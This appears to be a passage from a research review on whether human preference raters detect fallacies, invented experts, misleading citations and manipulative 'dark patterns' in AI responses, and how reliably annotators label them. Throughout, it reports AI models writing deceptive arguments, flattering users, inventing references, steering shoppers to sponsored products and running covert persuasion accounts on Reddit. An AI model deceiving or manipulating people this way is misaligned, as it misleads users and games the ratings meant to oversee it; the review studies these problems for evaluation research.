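Without a stated author, participants rated fallacious comments 1.47 points below sound ones, a large gap on a five-point scale. Naming a human author cut the gap to 0.42 points. Participants seem to have looked less hard for faults rather than simply being kinder to human writers, since the label barely affected their ratings of sound comments. The two groups that saw a human as the main author also finished about three minutes sooner.

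Nahar and colleagues conclude that this bias is mainly a human weakness, because the ratings of three language models hardly changed with the label. But whenever the label didn't name a human as the main author, people distinguished fallacious from sound comments at least as sharply as the models did. With no label, the gap between the models' ratings of sound and fallacious comments was 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.80 for GPT-5.2 and 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, who, unlike the models, had read a brief introduction to fallacies. Newer models may also do better.

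Raters of chat assistants usually know that a model wrote both responses, so the gap of 1.28 under the AI label is the most relevant to them. It is probably close to a best case for detecting fallacies, because participants knew that the study was about errors in reasoning, were asked about logic, and saw a fallacy in half the comments. Someone giving an overall preference has to notice the fallacy unprompted, often in a much longer text, and then decide how much it matters. Participants also judged each comment alone instead of comparing two. The experiment therefore shows that people can rate a comment lower for a fallacy when they are looking for one, but it doesn't show that a fallacy makes raters less likely to prefer a response.

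Participants gave low ratings to slippery slopes and appeals to what most people believe, but were more lenient towards hasty generalizations and false dilemmas, which present two options when there are more. A hasty generalization may be harder to spot because its example can be both true and relevant, and only the step from one case to the next is wrong.

### Invented experts and invented figures

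In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether deceptive arguments change people's minds. They began with 3,360 arguments by models from four families and sorted the deceptive tactics into eight strategies. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 write new arguments of 250 to 300 words on ten topics, such as lab-grown meat and drone registration.

On each of ten topics, the 602 participants rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument, and rated their agreement again. Five of the arguments supported the participant's existing view and five opposed it. Eight groups of about 60 people read arguments that used a single strategy, and a ninth read arguments that combined three. A control group read arguments that used only facts to support the same positions.

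The table gives the share of arguments that moved participants in the intended direction, for the four strategies where it differed significantly between supporting and opposing arguments:

| Strategy | What the argument does | Argument supports the participant's view | Argument opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Invents facts or selects from real ones | 35.2% | 69.7% |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Keeps the claim vague and challenges others to disprove it | 28.2% | 57.3% |
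| Authority misuse | Invents endorsements, quotes experts out of context or cites them outside their field | 27.0% | 39.7% |
| Topic manipulation | Attacks a distorted version of the opposing view, or the people who hold it | 27.3% | 39.0% |

The rating scale accounts for part of the difference between the last two columns. Someone who starts at 6 can move up by only one point but down by five, so opposing arguments can shift the rating further. The comparison with the control group is more informative because that group had the same limits.

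Among participants who disagreed with the argument, only information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation changed opinions significantly more than the factual arguments did. False authority, distorting the other side's view and logical fallacies did not. Combining emotional appeals, manipulative framing and information manipulation was no more persuasive than the strongest single strategy.

This is some evidence that not every rhetorical trick beats an honest argument. But the factual arguments were also written to persuade, and an invented endorsement that works about as well as real evidence would still be a serious problem. With about 60 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest advantage for the tricks.

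The categories also overlap. Yeo and colleagues illustrate authority misuse with a Nobel laureate who praises AI companions and a statement of support from 500 experts. They illustrate information manipulation with alarming figures about imported medicines, attributed to the World Health Organization. If the organization published no such figures, this is false authority as well. A famous name may therefore add little as an endorsement but a good deal when it makes an invented statistic look checkable. The experiment doesn't separate these two uses, or inventing facts from selecting true ones, so the 69.7% can't be read as the success rate of misrepresentation alone.

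Participants who said they were familiar with a topic were harder to sway, especially with the two most effective strategies. Those who did better on a three-question test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were also harder to sway. General trust in AI made no detectable difference. Developers might therefore gain more from raters who know the subject than from raters who are suspicious of AI, although participants estimated their own familiarity.

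These experiments all measured persuasion. Participants never saw two responses side by side or said which was better written or more helpful. A rater who finds an argument convincing will probably tend to prefer it, but a rater may also choose a clear and balanced answer without changing their mind. Yeo and colleagues also chose the topics on which people were most often neutral, where opinions are easier to change than on abortion or immigration.

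### Noticing a flaw and choosing it anyway

Readers can doubt a figure and still give credit to the argument built on it. In a follow-up, Yeo and colleagues had ten people think aloud as they read. One thought a statistic was absurdly high but found the argument plausible without it. Another said they couldn't tell whether the figures were real, yet moved two points towards the argument on a ban on petrol cars. Ten interviews are too few to show how common this is.

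In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) came closer to a preference rating by having participants choose between two responses. They interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about 11 scenarios, each with a neutral response and one containing a "dark pattern", a manipulative tactic such as excessive flattery, product promotion or pretended expertise. The researchers wrote both versions and kept them similar in length and tone. The interviewer first asked whether either response felt manipulative or deceptive, then explained the tactic to anyone who had seen nothing wrong, and only then asked which response the person preferred.

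The paper reports that participants recognized the manipulation in 310 of 374 comparisons (82.9%). In 57 of those 310 cases (18.4%), they preferred the manipulative response anyway.

The recognition figure is doubtful. The paper also reports that participants recognized about 7.5 of the 11 tactics on average, or about 255 cases (68%). For excessive flattery, it reports that 17 people recognized the tactic but gives preferences for 25 who did. The larger numbers may include people who saw the problem only after the interviewer explained it. If so, 68% is the better estimate of what people noticed on their own, and the 18.4% covers people who knew about the manipulation, some only because it was explained to them.

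Acceptance varied widely by tactic. Only 1 of 31 people preferred a response after recognizing that it promoted a product, compared with 7 of 27 for politically slanted answers and 8 of 25 for flattery. The highest share was 10 of 19, for a response that drew on a paywalled article. That response may be unfair to the publisher, but it gives the reader more of what they asked for, so preferring it is hardly an error about quality. Without this scenario, the overall share falls to 47 of 291, or 16%.

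Participants gave understandable reasons for accepting the rest. In the flattery scenario, the assistant guessed the user's IQ. One participant didn't entirely believe the high number but accepted that response because they wanted an exact figure and the neutral response was vague.

Ordinary raters would probably choose manipulative responses more often than these participants did, since nobody asks them about manipulation first. By the later scenarios, participants must also have expected a trick. Without knowing how often participants preferred the manipulative response when they missed the tactic, readers can't tell how much recognizing it lowers the response's chance of being chosen.

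#### Obvious and subtle manipulation

Blatant false authority was easy to spot. When a chatbot claimed to be a licensed mental health counsellor and gave a licence number, 29 of 34 people called it manipulative. Slightly more, 31 of 34, recognised manipulation in product promotion and in a role-play that became sexual with a 14-year-old. Only 19 objected to needless length and 17 to excessive flattery, which many took for thoroughness or good manners.

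Response B's chemist is more like the second group, because it is normal for an answer to quote an expert. Shi and colleagues included a scenario closer to this, in which the assistant supplied academic references that were probably invented. Some participants suspected this, and one recognized the problem immediately because ChatGPT had often given them links that didn't match the content. People may therefore get better at spotting false citations after being misled by a few.

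Reading the neutral response sometimes helped participants notice the manipulation in the other one. In one scenario, a user said they had stopped taking their medication, and the assistant congratulated them on a spiritual awakening. One participant found this heart-warming, but felt deceived after reading the other response, which advised talking to a doctor. Comparing responses can help in this way only when one of them avoids the flaw.

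### Advice people like and advice that helps

Preferring a flawed response does less damage if the response still leads people to the right answer. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) measured both which advice people preferred and whether it led them to the right answer. Their 98 participants judged whether 40 claims were true and could ask for advice before answering, which they did 77% of the time. The researchers wrote the advice in eight styles and presented each style as a separate adviser with its own animal picture. Participants learned after each claim whether they had been right, and they ranked the advisers at the end.

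Participants judged 56% of claims correctly before advice and 72% after it. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points, and a plain statement of the relevant evidence also clearly helped, but participants ranked both kinds of advice in the middle. Their favourite adviser used red herrings, which are details that distract from the point at issue. Its advice raised accuracy by about 10 points, which was not statistically significant.

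The red herrings were mild, however. For the claim that nitrogen was discovered in 1772, the original evidence was that Daniel Rutherford discovered it that year. The adviser instead said that Rutherford first called nitrogen "noxious air" in 1772, and explained why. A reader could reasonably conclude from this that the claim was true. Participants said they liked this adviser because it gave facts and context quickly, which is an accurate description of its answer here.

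The contrast between preference and accuracy is also weaker because each adviser always dealt with the same five claims. If the red-herring adviser happened to get easier ones, participants would have answered many of them correctly without help, leaving less room for improvement. They would also have seen many "correct" messages next to that adviser's picture, which might have made them prefer it because they were often right, regardless of how much its advice helped.

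The experiment's results on deliberate deception were somewhat encouraging. One adviser added misleading questions, such as whether a series set in New York might really be set in Los Angeles because its production company worked there. Participants ranked it near the bottom, and some complained that it argued for the wrong answer. Their accuracy still rose slightly after its advice. They may have seen through the question and thought harder, or they may just have become more suspicious. Suspicion alone could have raised accuracy because 65% of the claims were false, so answering "false" every time would have scored nine points higher than participants did on their own.

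Participants were mainly judging truth here, and they ranked advisers after five claims with each instead of choosing between two responses. They also got immediate feedback on whether the advice had led them to the right answer, which preference raters almost never get. Five claims per style are too few to establish that this feedback failed to steer people towards the most useful adviser, but if it did fail, raters without it are unlikely to do better.

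### Citations that don't support the claim

The experiments above used texts that researchers had written or selected. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed votes by members of the public on answers to their own questions. Over seven weeks in 2025, visitors to a section of Chatbot Arena cast 12,652 votes comparing responses from models that could search the web and cite what they found.

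The researchers took about 800 of the conversations and used a language model to break each response into claims. They retrieved the web page cited for each claim and used the model to classify the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. They then added the number of claims in each category to a Bradley–Terry model, just as style control adds length and formatting.

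Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. When two responses are otherwise equal, a typical lead in either kind of citation raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. If voters had checked the links and cared about what they found, irrelevant citations should have had no effect or a negative one.

When Miroyan and colleagues looked at examples of "irrelevant" citations, they found invented connections between claim and source, loosely related pages, and claims that departed subtly from what the source said. These fit the definition of false authority, and some are also misrepresentation. This evidence comes closest of any on these flaws to what a developer needs to know, because the votes are real preference ratings and the flaws arose naturally.

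Some of the apparent reward for citations may be due to length, since longer responses have room for more citations of both kinds and also won more votes. Voters may also have rewarded correct claims despite their irrelevant citations. If the language model often labelled supporting pages as irrelevant, the two weights would look more alike than they should. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and call for controlled experiments.

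Voters didn't simply favour the most respectable sources, either. With the number of citations held constant, links to technology sites, community blogs and social media were associated with slightly more votes, and links to Wikipedia with slightly fewer. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad or too old for the question. In one example, the losing response cited Wikipedia for sports news, while the winner cited a news outlet with more recent information. In such cases, voters may have been judging the content well.

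#### Votes on scientific questions

A similar arena for questions about scientific literature produced the opposite result. *SciArena* (2025) used the model o4-mini to sort citations into those that supported the response and those that were irrelevant or contradicted it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.155 and the others −0.154, so bad citations counted against a response about as much as good ones counted in its favor.

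The *SciArena* result is the best evidence that people can penalize unsupported citations in ordinary voting, without a warning or a separate question about accuracy. People who ask about scientific papers may be more used to checking references, or may already know the papers. The two analyses are not quite comparable, because *SciArena* grouped irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, while *Search Arena* separated them. Voters' dislike of contradictions could therefore account for some of the negative weight in *SciArena*.

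The evidence on whether the number of citations alone sways raters is also mixed. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that literature reviews with more citations consistently received higher scores, and attributes this to a "visual signal of academic authority". But in its main example, the losing review had only five citations, which *OmniScientist* itself calls far too few, so raters had good reason to mark it down for ignoring most of the literature.

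*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reanalysed the *SciArena* votes and separated the number of citations from their variety. Voters preferred more varied citations but fewer of them overall, so adding references is not a reliable way to win votes, at least on scientific questions. The effects were small. An increase of one standard deviation in variety raised the chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 4.2 points for content that the other response lacked.

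### What a direct test would need

None of these studies identifies fallacies, selective quotation or invented experts in real preference data and then checks whether responses containing them lose. The citation analyses do this for one kind of flaw, but even they would miss response B's most harmful sentence, because its claim that three quarters of the firms kept up their output is true and a link to the trial report would count as a supporting citation.

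This evidence therefore lacks a direct test, in which trained annotators would label the flaws in both responses across a large sample of comparisons without knowing which response had won. A regression could then estimate how much each flaw lowers a response's chance of winning, with length, formatting and accuracy held constant.

The main obstacle is the number of comparisons needed. Suppose a false claim of authority lowers a response's chance of winning from 50% to 45%. Detecting that reliably takes about 800 comparisons in which only one response has the flaw. If 5% of comparisons fit that description, annotators would have to read about 16,000 pairs and check the sources in each. A sample the size of the one in *Search Arena* would contain only about 40 such comparisons. Language models could label the pairs much more cheaply, but someone would have to show that the models recognize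 these flaws at least as well as careful people do.

An experiment would need fewer votes and no search for rare cases. Researchers could take real responses, add a false claim of authority to a copy of each, and ask voters to compare each version with the same third response, since showing the two versions side by side would draw attention to the added claim. About 1,600 votes for each version would be enough to detect the same five-point drop. Asking voters afterwards whether they had noticed the claim and whether they believed it would help separate those who missed the flaw from those who saw it and didn't mind.

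## How consistently annotators label persuasive quality

To test whether false authority or selective quotation makes a response lose votes, researchers need annotators who can find these flaws. If two annotators read response B about the four-day week and only one flags the chemist's endorsement as misleading, it isn't clear that the response contains false authority, so researchers can't tell from the votes how raters treat that flaw.

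### Choosing, naming and judging

Studies of persuasive writing ask annotators to choose the more persuasive of two texts, name the technique a text uses, or judge whether a text misleads. Agreement on one task doesn't guarantee agreement on another. Suppose one of two responses cites a chemist's opinion of office hours. Two annotators might both find that response more persuasive and both label the citation an appeal to authority, but still disagree about whether it misleads, since one of them may assume that any reader will discount a chemist's opinion on that subject.

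The traditional names for persuasive techniques go back to Aristotle. Logos is persuasion through argument, pathos through the audience's emotions, and ethos through the speaker's character or standing. None of these is a flaw in itself. Quoting a chemist relies on ethos whether or not the subject is chemistry.

Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues proposed a more detailed scheme that divides the quality of an argument into logical, rhetorical and dialectical aspects. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) used it to compare experts, students and language models in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* An argument is logically strong if its premises are believable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. It is rhetorically strong if it persuades its audience, which depends on qualities such as credibility, emotional appeal, clarity and a sensible order. It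 is dialectically strong if it helps people settle the question, including by answering the main counterarguments. Response B may be rhetorically strong, but it fails dialectically because it never mentions the firms that had to answer customers every day. Someone asked only which response is "more persuasive" must decide how much that omission counts, if they notice it.

### Agreement from near zero to 0.87

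Two recent studies asked people to choose the more persuasive text, and agreement was low in both. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged 192 debates about the role of government among 13 students and nine language model set-ups. Crowdworkers then read pairs of four-turn excerpts and judged which speaker argued more persuasively or rated them equal. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) made people choose between two machine-written arguments for banning single-use plastics. Any two people picked the same argument only 56.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

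Agreement was much higher in an older dataset, from Pauli, Augenstein and Assent's *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024). The dataset paired short texts, such as headlines and debate remarks, with versions that a language model had rewritten to be more or less persuasive. Annotators chose which text used more persuasive language and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy.

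Other researchers had annotators identify persuasion techniques. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) studied chatbots that steered shoppers towards sponsored books. Two researchers coded the chatbots' book descriptions for tactics such as superlatives and invented facts. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) looked for eight reasoning biases in comments by AI accounts that University of Zurich researchers had secretly run on a Reddit debating forum. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) had three language models label the techniques in 10,600 messages in which people asked others to donate to charity.

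*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to the question of whether raters can recognize rhetorical flaws. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth. Annotators read a user's question and an assistant's reply, usually about a product or service, and judged whether the reply contained one of four flaws. Empty rhetoric is fluent language without substance. Unverified claims are confident assertions without support. Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement. The last flaw, which philosophers call paltering, is the use of true statements to create a false impression, as in response B's claim that three quarters of the firms kept up their output.

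| Study | Task | Annotators | Label set | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues | Choose the more persuasive speaker | 3,234 crowdworkers, 7 per pair | First, second or equal | Alpha 0.188 |
| Bamberger and colleagues | Choose the more persuasive argument | 288 crowdworkers, 10 pairs each | First or second | 56.0%, alpha 0.118 |
| Pauli and colleagues | Choose the text with more persuasive language | Crowdworkers with arts or humanities degrees, 3 per pair | Six-point scale | Alpha 0.61 |
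| Salvi and colleagues | Name the sales tactics | 2 researchers | 11 tactics | Mean kappa 0.87 |
| Jaidka and Ahmed | Check a model's labels for reasoning biases | 2 annotators | 8 biases | Kappa 0.835 |
| Petrova and colleagues | Name the persuasion strategy | 3 language models | 41 strategies | Kappa 0.38–0.54 |
| Liang and colleagues | Judge whether a reply contains a flaw | 1,200 crowdworkers, 10 per reply and flaw | Yes or no for each flaw | Alpha 0.18 for empty rhetoric, 0.18 for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering, 0.03 for weasel words |

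These numbers are only roughly comparable. For example, the alpha for the six-point scale counts small disagreements less than large ones, while the alpha for the debates counts a disagreement between "first" and "equal" as much as one between "first" and "second". But the gap between 0.03 and 0.87 is much too wide for the choice of statistic to explain.

### Why the figures differ so much

Annotators agree more when the texts differ more. In the dataset by Pauli and colleagues, a model rewrote one text in each pair to be more or less persuasive than the other, while Bamberger and colleagues drew both arguments in a pair from the same model, on the same side of the same question. Among the rewritten texts, annotators agreed more when the model had weakened the original than when it had strengthened it. Pauli and colleagues had chosen originals that were already persuasive, such as clickbait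 and propaganda, so a model had more room to weaken them. The weakened versions also tended to be shorter, so annotators may partly have been agreeing about length.

Annotators agree more when labels are clearly defined, especially when they can check the labels against a record. In the book study, a description counted as "hard fabrication" if it contradicted the shop's catalogue, for instance by inflating a rating. The two researchers agreed perfectly on this tactic. Their kappa was lowest, at 0.67, for "understated description", where they had to decide whether a chatbot had described a book with too little enthusiasm.

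The annotators who looked for paltering saw only the user's question and the assistant's reply. In the scenarios that Liang and colleagues wrote, the assistant often also knew about a drawback, such as a fund's high risks. Someone who reads only that a fund "has demonstrated strong returns" can't tell whether the reply omits a risk. The alpha of 0.11 is therefore poor evidence about whether people would recognize a misleading half-truth if they knew the omitted facts. With weasel words, annotators could see every "may" and "some", but honest and evasive hedges use the same words, and the definition doesn't distinguish them.

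Jaidka and Ahmed faced similar ambiguities. Their model at first flagged comments that criticized a bias in someone else's argument, and it flagged hedged claims as overconfident. They rewrote the definitions to exclude both. Emotional language remained difficult. The new definitions counted it as a bias only when it replaced reasoning, but the annotators still tended to flag it more readily than the model did.

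Training also matters. The two researchers who coded the book descriptions had written the definitions themselves over several rounds of coding and discussion. Their kappa of 0.87 shows that two people can learn to apply these definitions the same way, but a newcomer working only from the written codebook might not. By contrast, each of the 1,200 participants in *Machine Bullshit* read a definition, judged one reply for one flaw, and finished the survey in about five minutes, so they had no chance to settle on a consistent standard.

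Some procedures raise measured agreement by discarding annotations that disagree. Pauli and colleagues gave annotators practice examples and check questions, which should improve the work. They also had annotations redone when two people's kappa was 0.2 or lower, and they replaced 15.9% of the annotations in total. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues went further by keeping only the three sets of scores that agreed best when more than three students had scored an argument. If five people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least three would always give the same answer, so keeping the best-matching three would produce perfect agreement by chance. The real effect was certainly much smaller, because each student scored 15 dimensions and most arguments had few spare sets, but this selection still makes the students look more consistent than they were.

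Longer lists of labels give annotators more ways to disagree. Petrova and colleagues began with 45 strategies and merged some that were hard to tell apart, leaving 41. Their three models still had pairwise kappas of only 0.38 to 0.54. The kappas rose to between 0.44 and 0.62 when the strategies were grouped into 11 categories, and to between 0.66 and 0.75 when the models only had to decide whether a message tried to persuade or just kept the conversation going. But broad labels are less useful to a developer who wants to discourage a particular strategy, such as guilt-tripping, because they don't identify which strategy a message used.

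### When a label is rare

Most responses probably don't contain a false claim of authority, and low prevalence can make the same annotations look either excellent or almost worthless. Suppose two annotators each flag 5% of 1,000 responses:

| | Second annotator flags it | Second annotator doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator flags it | 10 | 40 |
| First annotator doesn't | 40 | 910 |

The two annotators give the same answer on 920 of 1,000 responses, or 92%. Two people who each flagged 5% of responses at random would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

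The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative for such cases. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no label,

chance agreement = 2 × q × (1 − q)

where q is the average share of items that the two annotators flag. Here that is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.91. The two measures rest on different ideas of luck. Kappa treats agreement on "no" as nearly automatic when almost everything is a "no". AC1 assumes that annotators guess only on difficult items, and that there are few of those when nearly every item gets the same label.

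The two annotators give a response the same label 92% of the time, but a third person who never flagged anything would agree with either of them 95% of the time. The AC1 of 0.91 also shows that they usually agree, after allowing for some guessing, but it isn't evidence that either can find false authority. The kappa of 0.16 is a reason not to rely on one person's flags. The annotators still agree about most responses, and they share ten flags, where random flagging would produce two or three.

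The most useful number for research on rhetorical flaws is how often one annotator agrees when the other flags a response. They agreed only 10 times in 50, or 20%.

The choice of agreement measure also affects comparisons between studies. On uncommon labels, AC1 is usually much higher than kappa or alpha for the same annotations. Hosking and colleagues reported an AC1 of 0.64 for factual errors, but comparing this with the alpha of 0.18 for unverified claims does not show that people agree three or four times as well about facts.

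Percent agreement can be high simply because a label is rare, and this happens in published results. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied which strategies a chatbot used to argue against conspiracy theories. Between nine and eleven people coded each of 300 sentences for seven strategies, such as citing evidence or building rapport, and GPT-4o coded the same sentences. GPT-4o matched the human majority on 91.75% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.62. If the people and the model used the labels about equally often, these figures imply that only about one decision in eight was a "yes", so a program that never detected any strategy would have matched the majority about 88% of the time. Kappa is the better guide here, and it suggests that the model was useful but far from perfect.

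In the book study, kappa is uninformative for one tactic. Salvi and colleagues report a kappa of 1.00 for "negative fabrication", but neither researcher found a case of it in the 75 descriptions. When both people always answer "no", observed and chance agreement are both 1, and the formula divides zero by zero. Excluding this tactic lowers the mean kappa only from 0.87 to about 0.86, but it remains unknown whether the two researchers would agree on what counts as a fabricated negative claim.

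Unreliable flags also increase the number of comparisons needed to detect a flaw's effect on votes. If a flaw lowers a response's win rate by five percentage points but only half of the flagged responses really contain it, the average drop among flagged responses is 2.5 points, and detecting it takes about 3,200 comparisons instead of 800.

### Confirming a machine's label

People agree far more when they check an existing label than when they label from scratch. In a second study by Liang and colleagues, 300 participants saw the labels and reasoning of o3-mini, the language model used as a judge, and said whether they agreed. They did so in 89% to 96% of cases, depending on the flaw. For weasel words, the rate was 90%, although people who labelled this flaw from scratch had agreed barely more than chance would predict.

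The model's reasoning may have pointed out real evasions that people had missed. It may also have persuaded them whether or not it was right, and the paper acknowledges that the design probably influenced participants. Showing other participants equally fluent reasoning for the opposite label would help separate these explanations. If 90% of them also agreed, the original 90% agreement would be very weak evidence that the model had found real evasions.

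The same problem may account for the kappa of 0.835 in the study of covert persuasive agents. A language model, Llama 3.3, labelled the comments, and two annotators then marked each label in a sample of about 400 as right or wrong. The percentages that Jaidka and Ahmed report for each bias correspond to 21 rejections by one annotator and 16 by the other, out of 399, with only two labels rejected by both.

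The kappa of 0.835 seems to compare the two annotators' labels after each had corrected the same initial set, so the labels matched wherever neither annotator objected. The annotators' actual task was to decide whether each label was wrong. They agreed on this 92% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.07 and an AC1 of about 0.91, very close to the figures in the invented example with 1,000 responses.

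The two annotators may have agreed because the model's labels were nearly always right, in which case two people labeling from scratch might also have agreed well. But they may have simply accepted most of the labels they saw, and the design can't distinguish these explanations. The paper describes its accuracy figures as an upper bound because the annotators' feedback on the same sample had also shaped the final definitions.

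Petrova and colleagues were more cautious with a similar check. An expert in persuasive dialogue reviewed 100 of the model's labels and confirmed 84. The researchers reported this as accuracy rather than kappa because the expert had seen the model's labels and so wasn't labelling independently.

None of these checks covered the labels for appeals to authority in the Reddit comments, for which Jaidka and Ahmed relied on an earlier validation of the same scheme on other texts. They found references to outside sources, such as laws and research reports, in 74.8% of comments. The label also applies to comments that quote a report accurately, so this figure isn't a rate of false authority.

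### Is persuasion too subjective to label?

Robinson and colleagues say that low agreement on persuasiveness is to be expected because persuasiveness is subjective, and that it does not reflect noise. Bamberger and colleagues explain their 56% in the same way. This explanation clearly has some merit, since one reader can be moved by a statistic and another by a story without either being wrong.

But low agreement alone can't show that differences in taste are the cause, because careless clicking would also lower agreement. Neither agreement figure measures whether people would make the same choice again.

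The debate study provides some indirect evidence that doesn't clearly favour the subjective account. Both excerpts in a pair argued for the same political side, so readers' politics gave them no simple reason to prefer one. Participants also rated how sure they were of each choice. If some pairs had an obvious winner and others depended on taste, participants should have been confident about the same pairs, yet alpha for confidence was only 0.04. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the calculation treated "confident" and "very confident" as completely different answers, and some people are surer than others about everything.

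The dataset of rewritten texts limits the defence. Its annotators agreed fairly well (alpha of 0.61) when the texts differed greatly and the question was about language. Their question was arguably easier, since a person can see that a text is trying hard to persuade without feeling persuaded. Still, much of the disagreement in the plastics study that looks like irreducible differences in taste could come from the difficulty of choosing between two similar arguments.

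Low agreement is much harder to excuse as subjectivity when annotators judge whether a text misleads. For example, whether a fund is risky and whether a reply mentioned the risk are questions of fact. People can reasonably disagree about how serious an omission must be to count as misleading, but a developer could settle much of that disagreement by giving annotators examples. Low agreement on this task more likely means that annotators lacked information, time or a clear standard.

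### Stable rankings from unstable labels

Researchers also defend noisy labels by pointing out that their averages are stable. In the debate study, Robinson and colleagues ranked all 22 debaters from the crowdworkers' choices, then made separate rankings from the choices of men, women, age groups and political groups. Nearly all closely matched the overall ranking, with an alpha of 0.991 for women and 0.990 for left-leaning readers. The lowest alpha was 0.776, for readers over 70.

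These figures overstate the stability because each group's choices also count toward the overall ranking. Women made 58% of the choices behind that ranking, so comparing their ranking with it partly compares their choices with themselves. This is a smaller problem for right-leaning readers, who made only 14% of the choices and still reached 0.922.

Much of the match also comes from readers agreeing that the models beat the students. All nine model set-ups ranked above all 13 students. If two groups of readers agreed only on that, and ordered the debaters at random within each set, their rankings would still have an alpha of about 0.73. Most groups scored considerably higher, so readers agreed on more than the gap between models and students. The over-70s, who made only 174 choices in total, scored barely higher than 0.73.

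The defence therefore holds for rankings, since each debater's place depended on 882 individual choices. But only seven of those choices concern any single pair of excerpts. Even if the average over hundreds of responses is stable, it does little to show whether a particular response is manipulative.

Stable rankings can also measure the wrong thing. The debating platform recorded a winner whenever a debater conceded or withdrew their opening claim. The ranking based on these results was quite different, with an alpha of 0.41 between the two rankings. A student came first, and students took five of the top ten places. Robinson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between sounding persuasive and arguing well. That may be right, but models lost only when they conceded or withdrew their claim, so a model that rarely did either could rise in the second ranking without arguing any better.

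In the charity study, too, a result stayed similar when different models supplied the labels. By all three models' labels, conversations in which the persuader tried to induce guilt ended in a donation about 23 percentage points less often than others. Yet the models flagged 104, 35 and 36 conversations, with only 16 flagged by all three. It is reassuring that the result doesn't depend on one model, but this doesn't show that the labels identify guilt-tripping. People may resort to guilt when the other person is already reluctant, as Petrova and colleagues acknowledge, and the models may sometimes mistake any strained conversation for guilt-tripping. Models that detected strained conversations instead would also produce similar results.

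### Language models as annotators of rhetoric

Several of these studies use a language model to label texts at scale, on the grounds that it agrees with the human majority more often than people agree with each other. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority on 72.0% of the plastics arguments, while two people agreed with each other on 56.0%. This comparison makes the model look better than it should, because a majority label is much easier to match than another individual's label.

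If 67% of people prefer one argument and 33% the other in every pair, two people chosen at random will agree 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% of the time, which is the observed rate. A typical person will match the majority 67% of the time. If some pairs divide people more evenly than others, this figure will be a little lower, but it can't be much higher. The model's 72% should therefore be compared with at most 67%. With only 50 pairs, the model's figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the model may be no better than a typical participant.

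Bamberger and colleagues also used a test that leaves out one person at a time and compares how closely the model and that person match everyone else. The model did at least as well 84.1% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it appears because ties count in the model's favour, and with two options they tie whenever they make the same choice. If the test compares them pair by pair, an ordinary participant in the model's place would score about 78%, and random guesses would score about 66%.

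In *Machine Bullshit*, o3-mini matched the majority of ten people on 70% of replies for empty rhetoric (kappa 0.41), 70% for paltering (0.39), 83.3% for weasel words (0.21) and 90% for unverified claims (0.80). By the Spearman–Brown formula, an alpha of 0.18 for one person corresponds to a reliability of about 0.69 for an average of ten, so their majority is fairly dependable. For weasel words, where alpha was 0.03, the reliability for ten people is only about 0.24, so matching their majority is weak evidence of accurate labeling.

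The weasel-word result is even weaker. With 30 replies, an agreement of 83.3% and a kappa of 0.21 are possible only if the majority and o3-mini both said "yes" to 24 replies, both said "no" to one, and disagreed about five. A program that always answered "yes" would have matched the majority at least as often as o3-mini did. The result for unverified claims is much more convincing because the majority's answers about them were split fairly evenly between yes and no.

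Liang and colleagues place particular weight on replies where at least 80% of annotators agreed, because the model matched the majority on all of them. But agreement this high can also arise by chance when one answer is common. If ten annotators each said "yes" 70% of the time regardless of a reply's content, at least eight would agree on 38% of replies.

The best match came from the book study, where GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each labelled the descriptions. Salvi and colleagues counted a tactic as present only if all three models found it, and the resulting labels had a mean kappa of 0.88 with the two researchers' consensus. The models had the codebook and the catalogue data, so they could check a claim about a rating against the real one. This is good evidence that current models can apply well-defined labels about as consistently as the people who wrote them, at least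 when the models have the relevant facts.

A model's agreement with itself is weaker evidence, because it measures how repeatable the model's scores are. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both now obsolete, the same prompt at least three times and treated each run as a separate annotator. With one version of the prompt, GPT-3.5 gave most arguments a middling score, while the experts used low, medium and high scores about equally. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also found that adding models to a group of human annotators can raise the group's agreement, but this would happen with any annotators who give similar scores, whether or not those scores are right.

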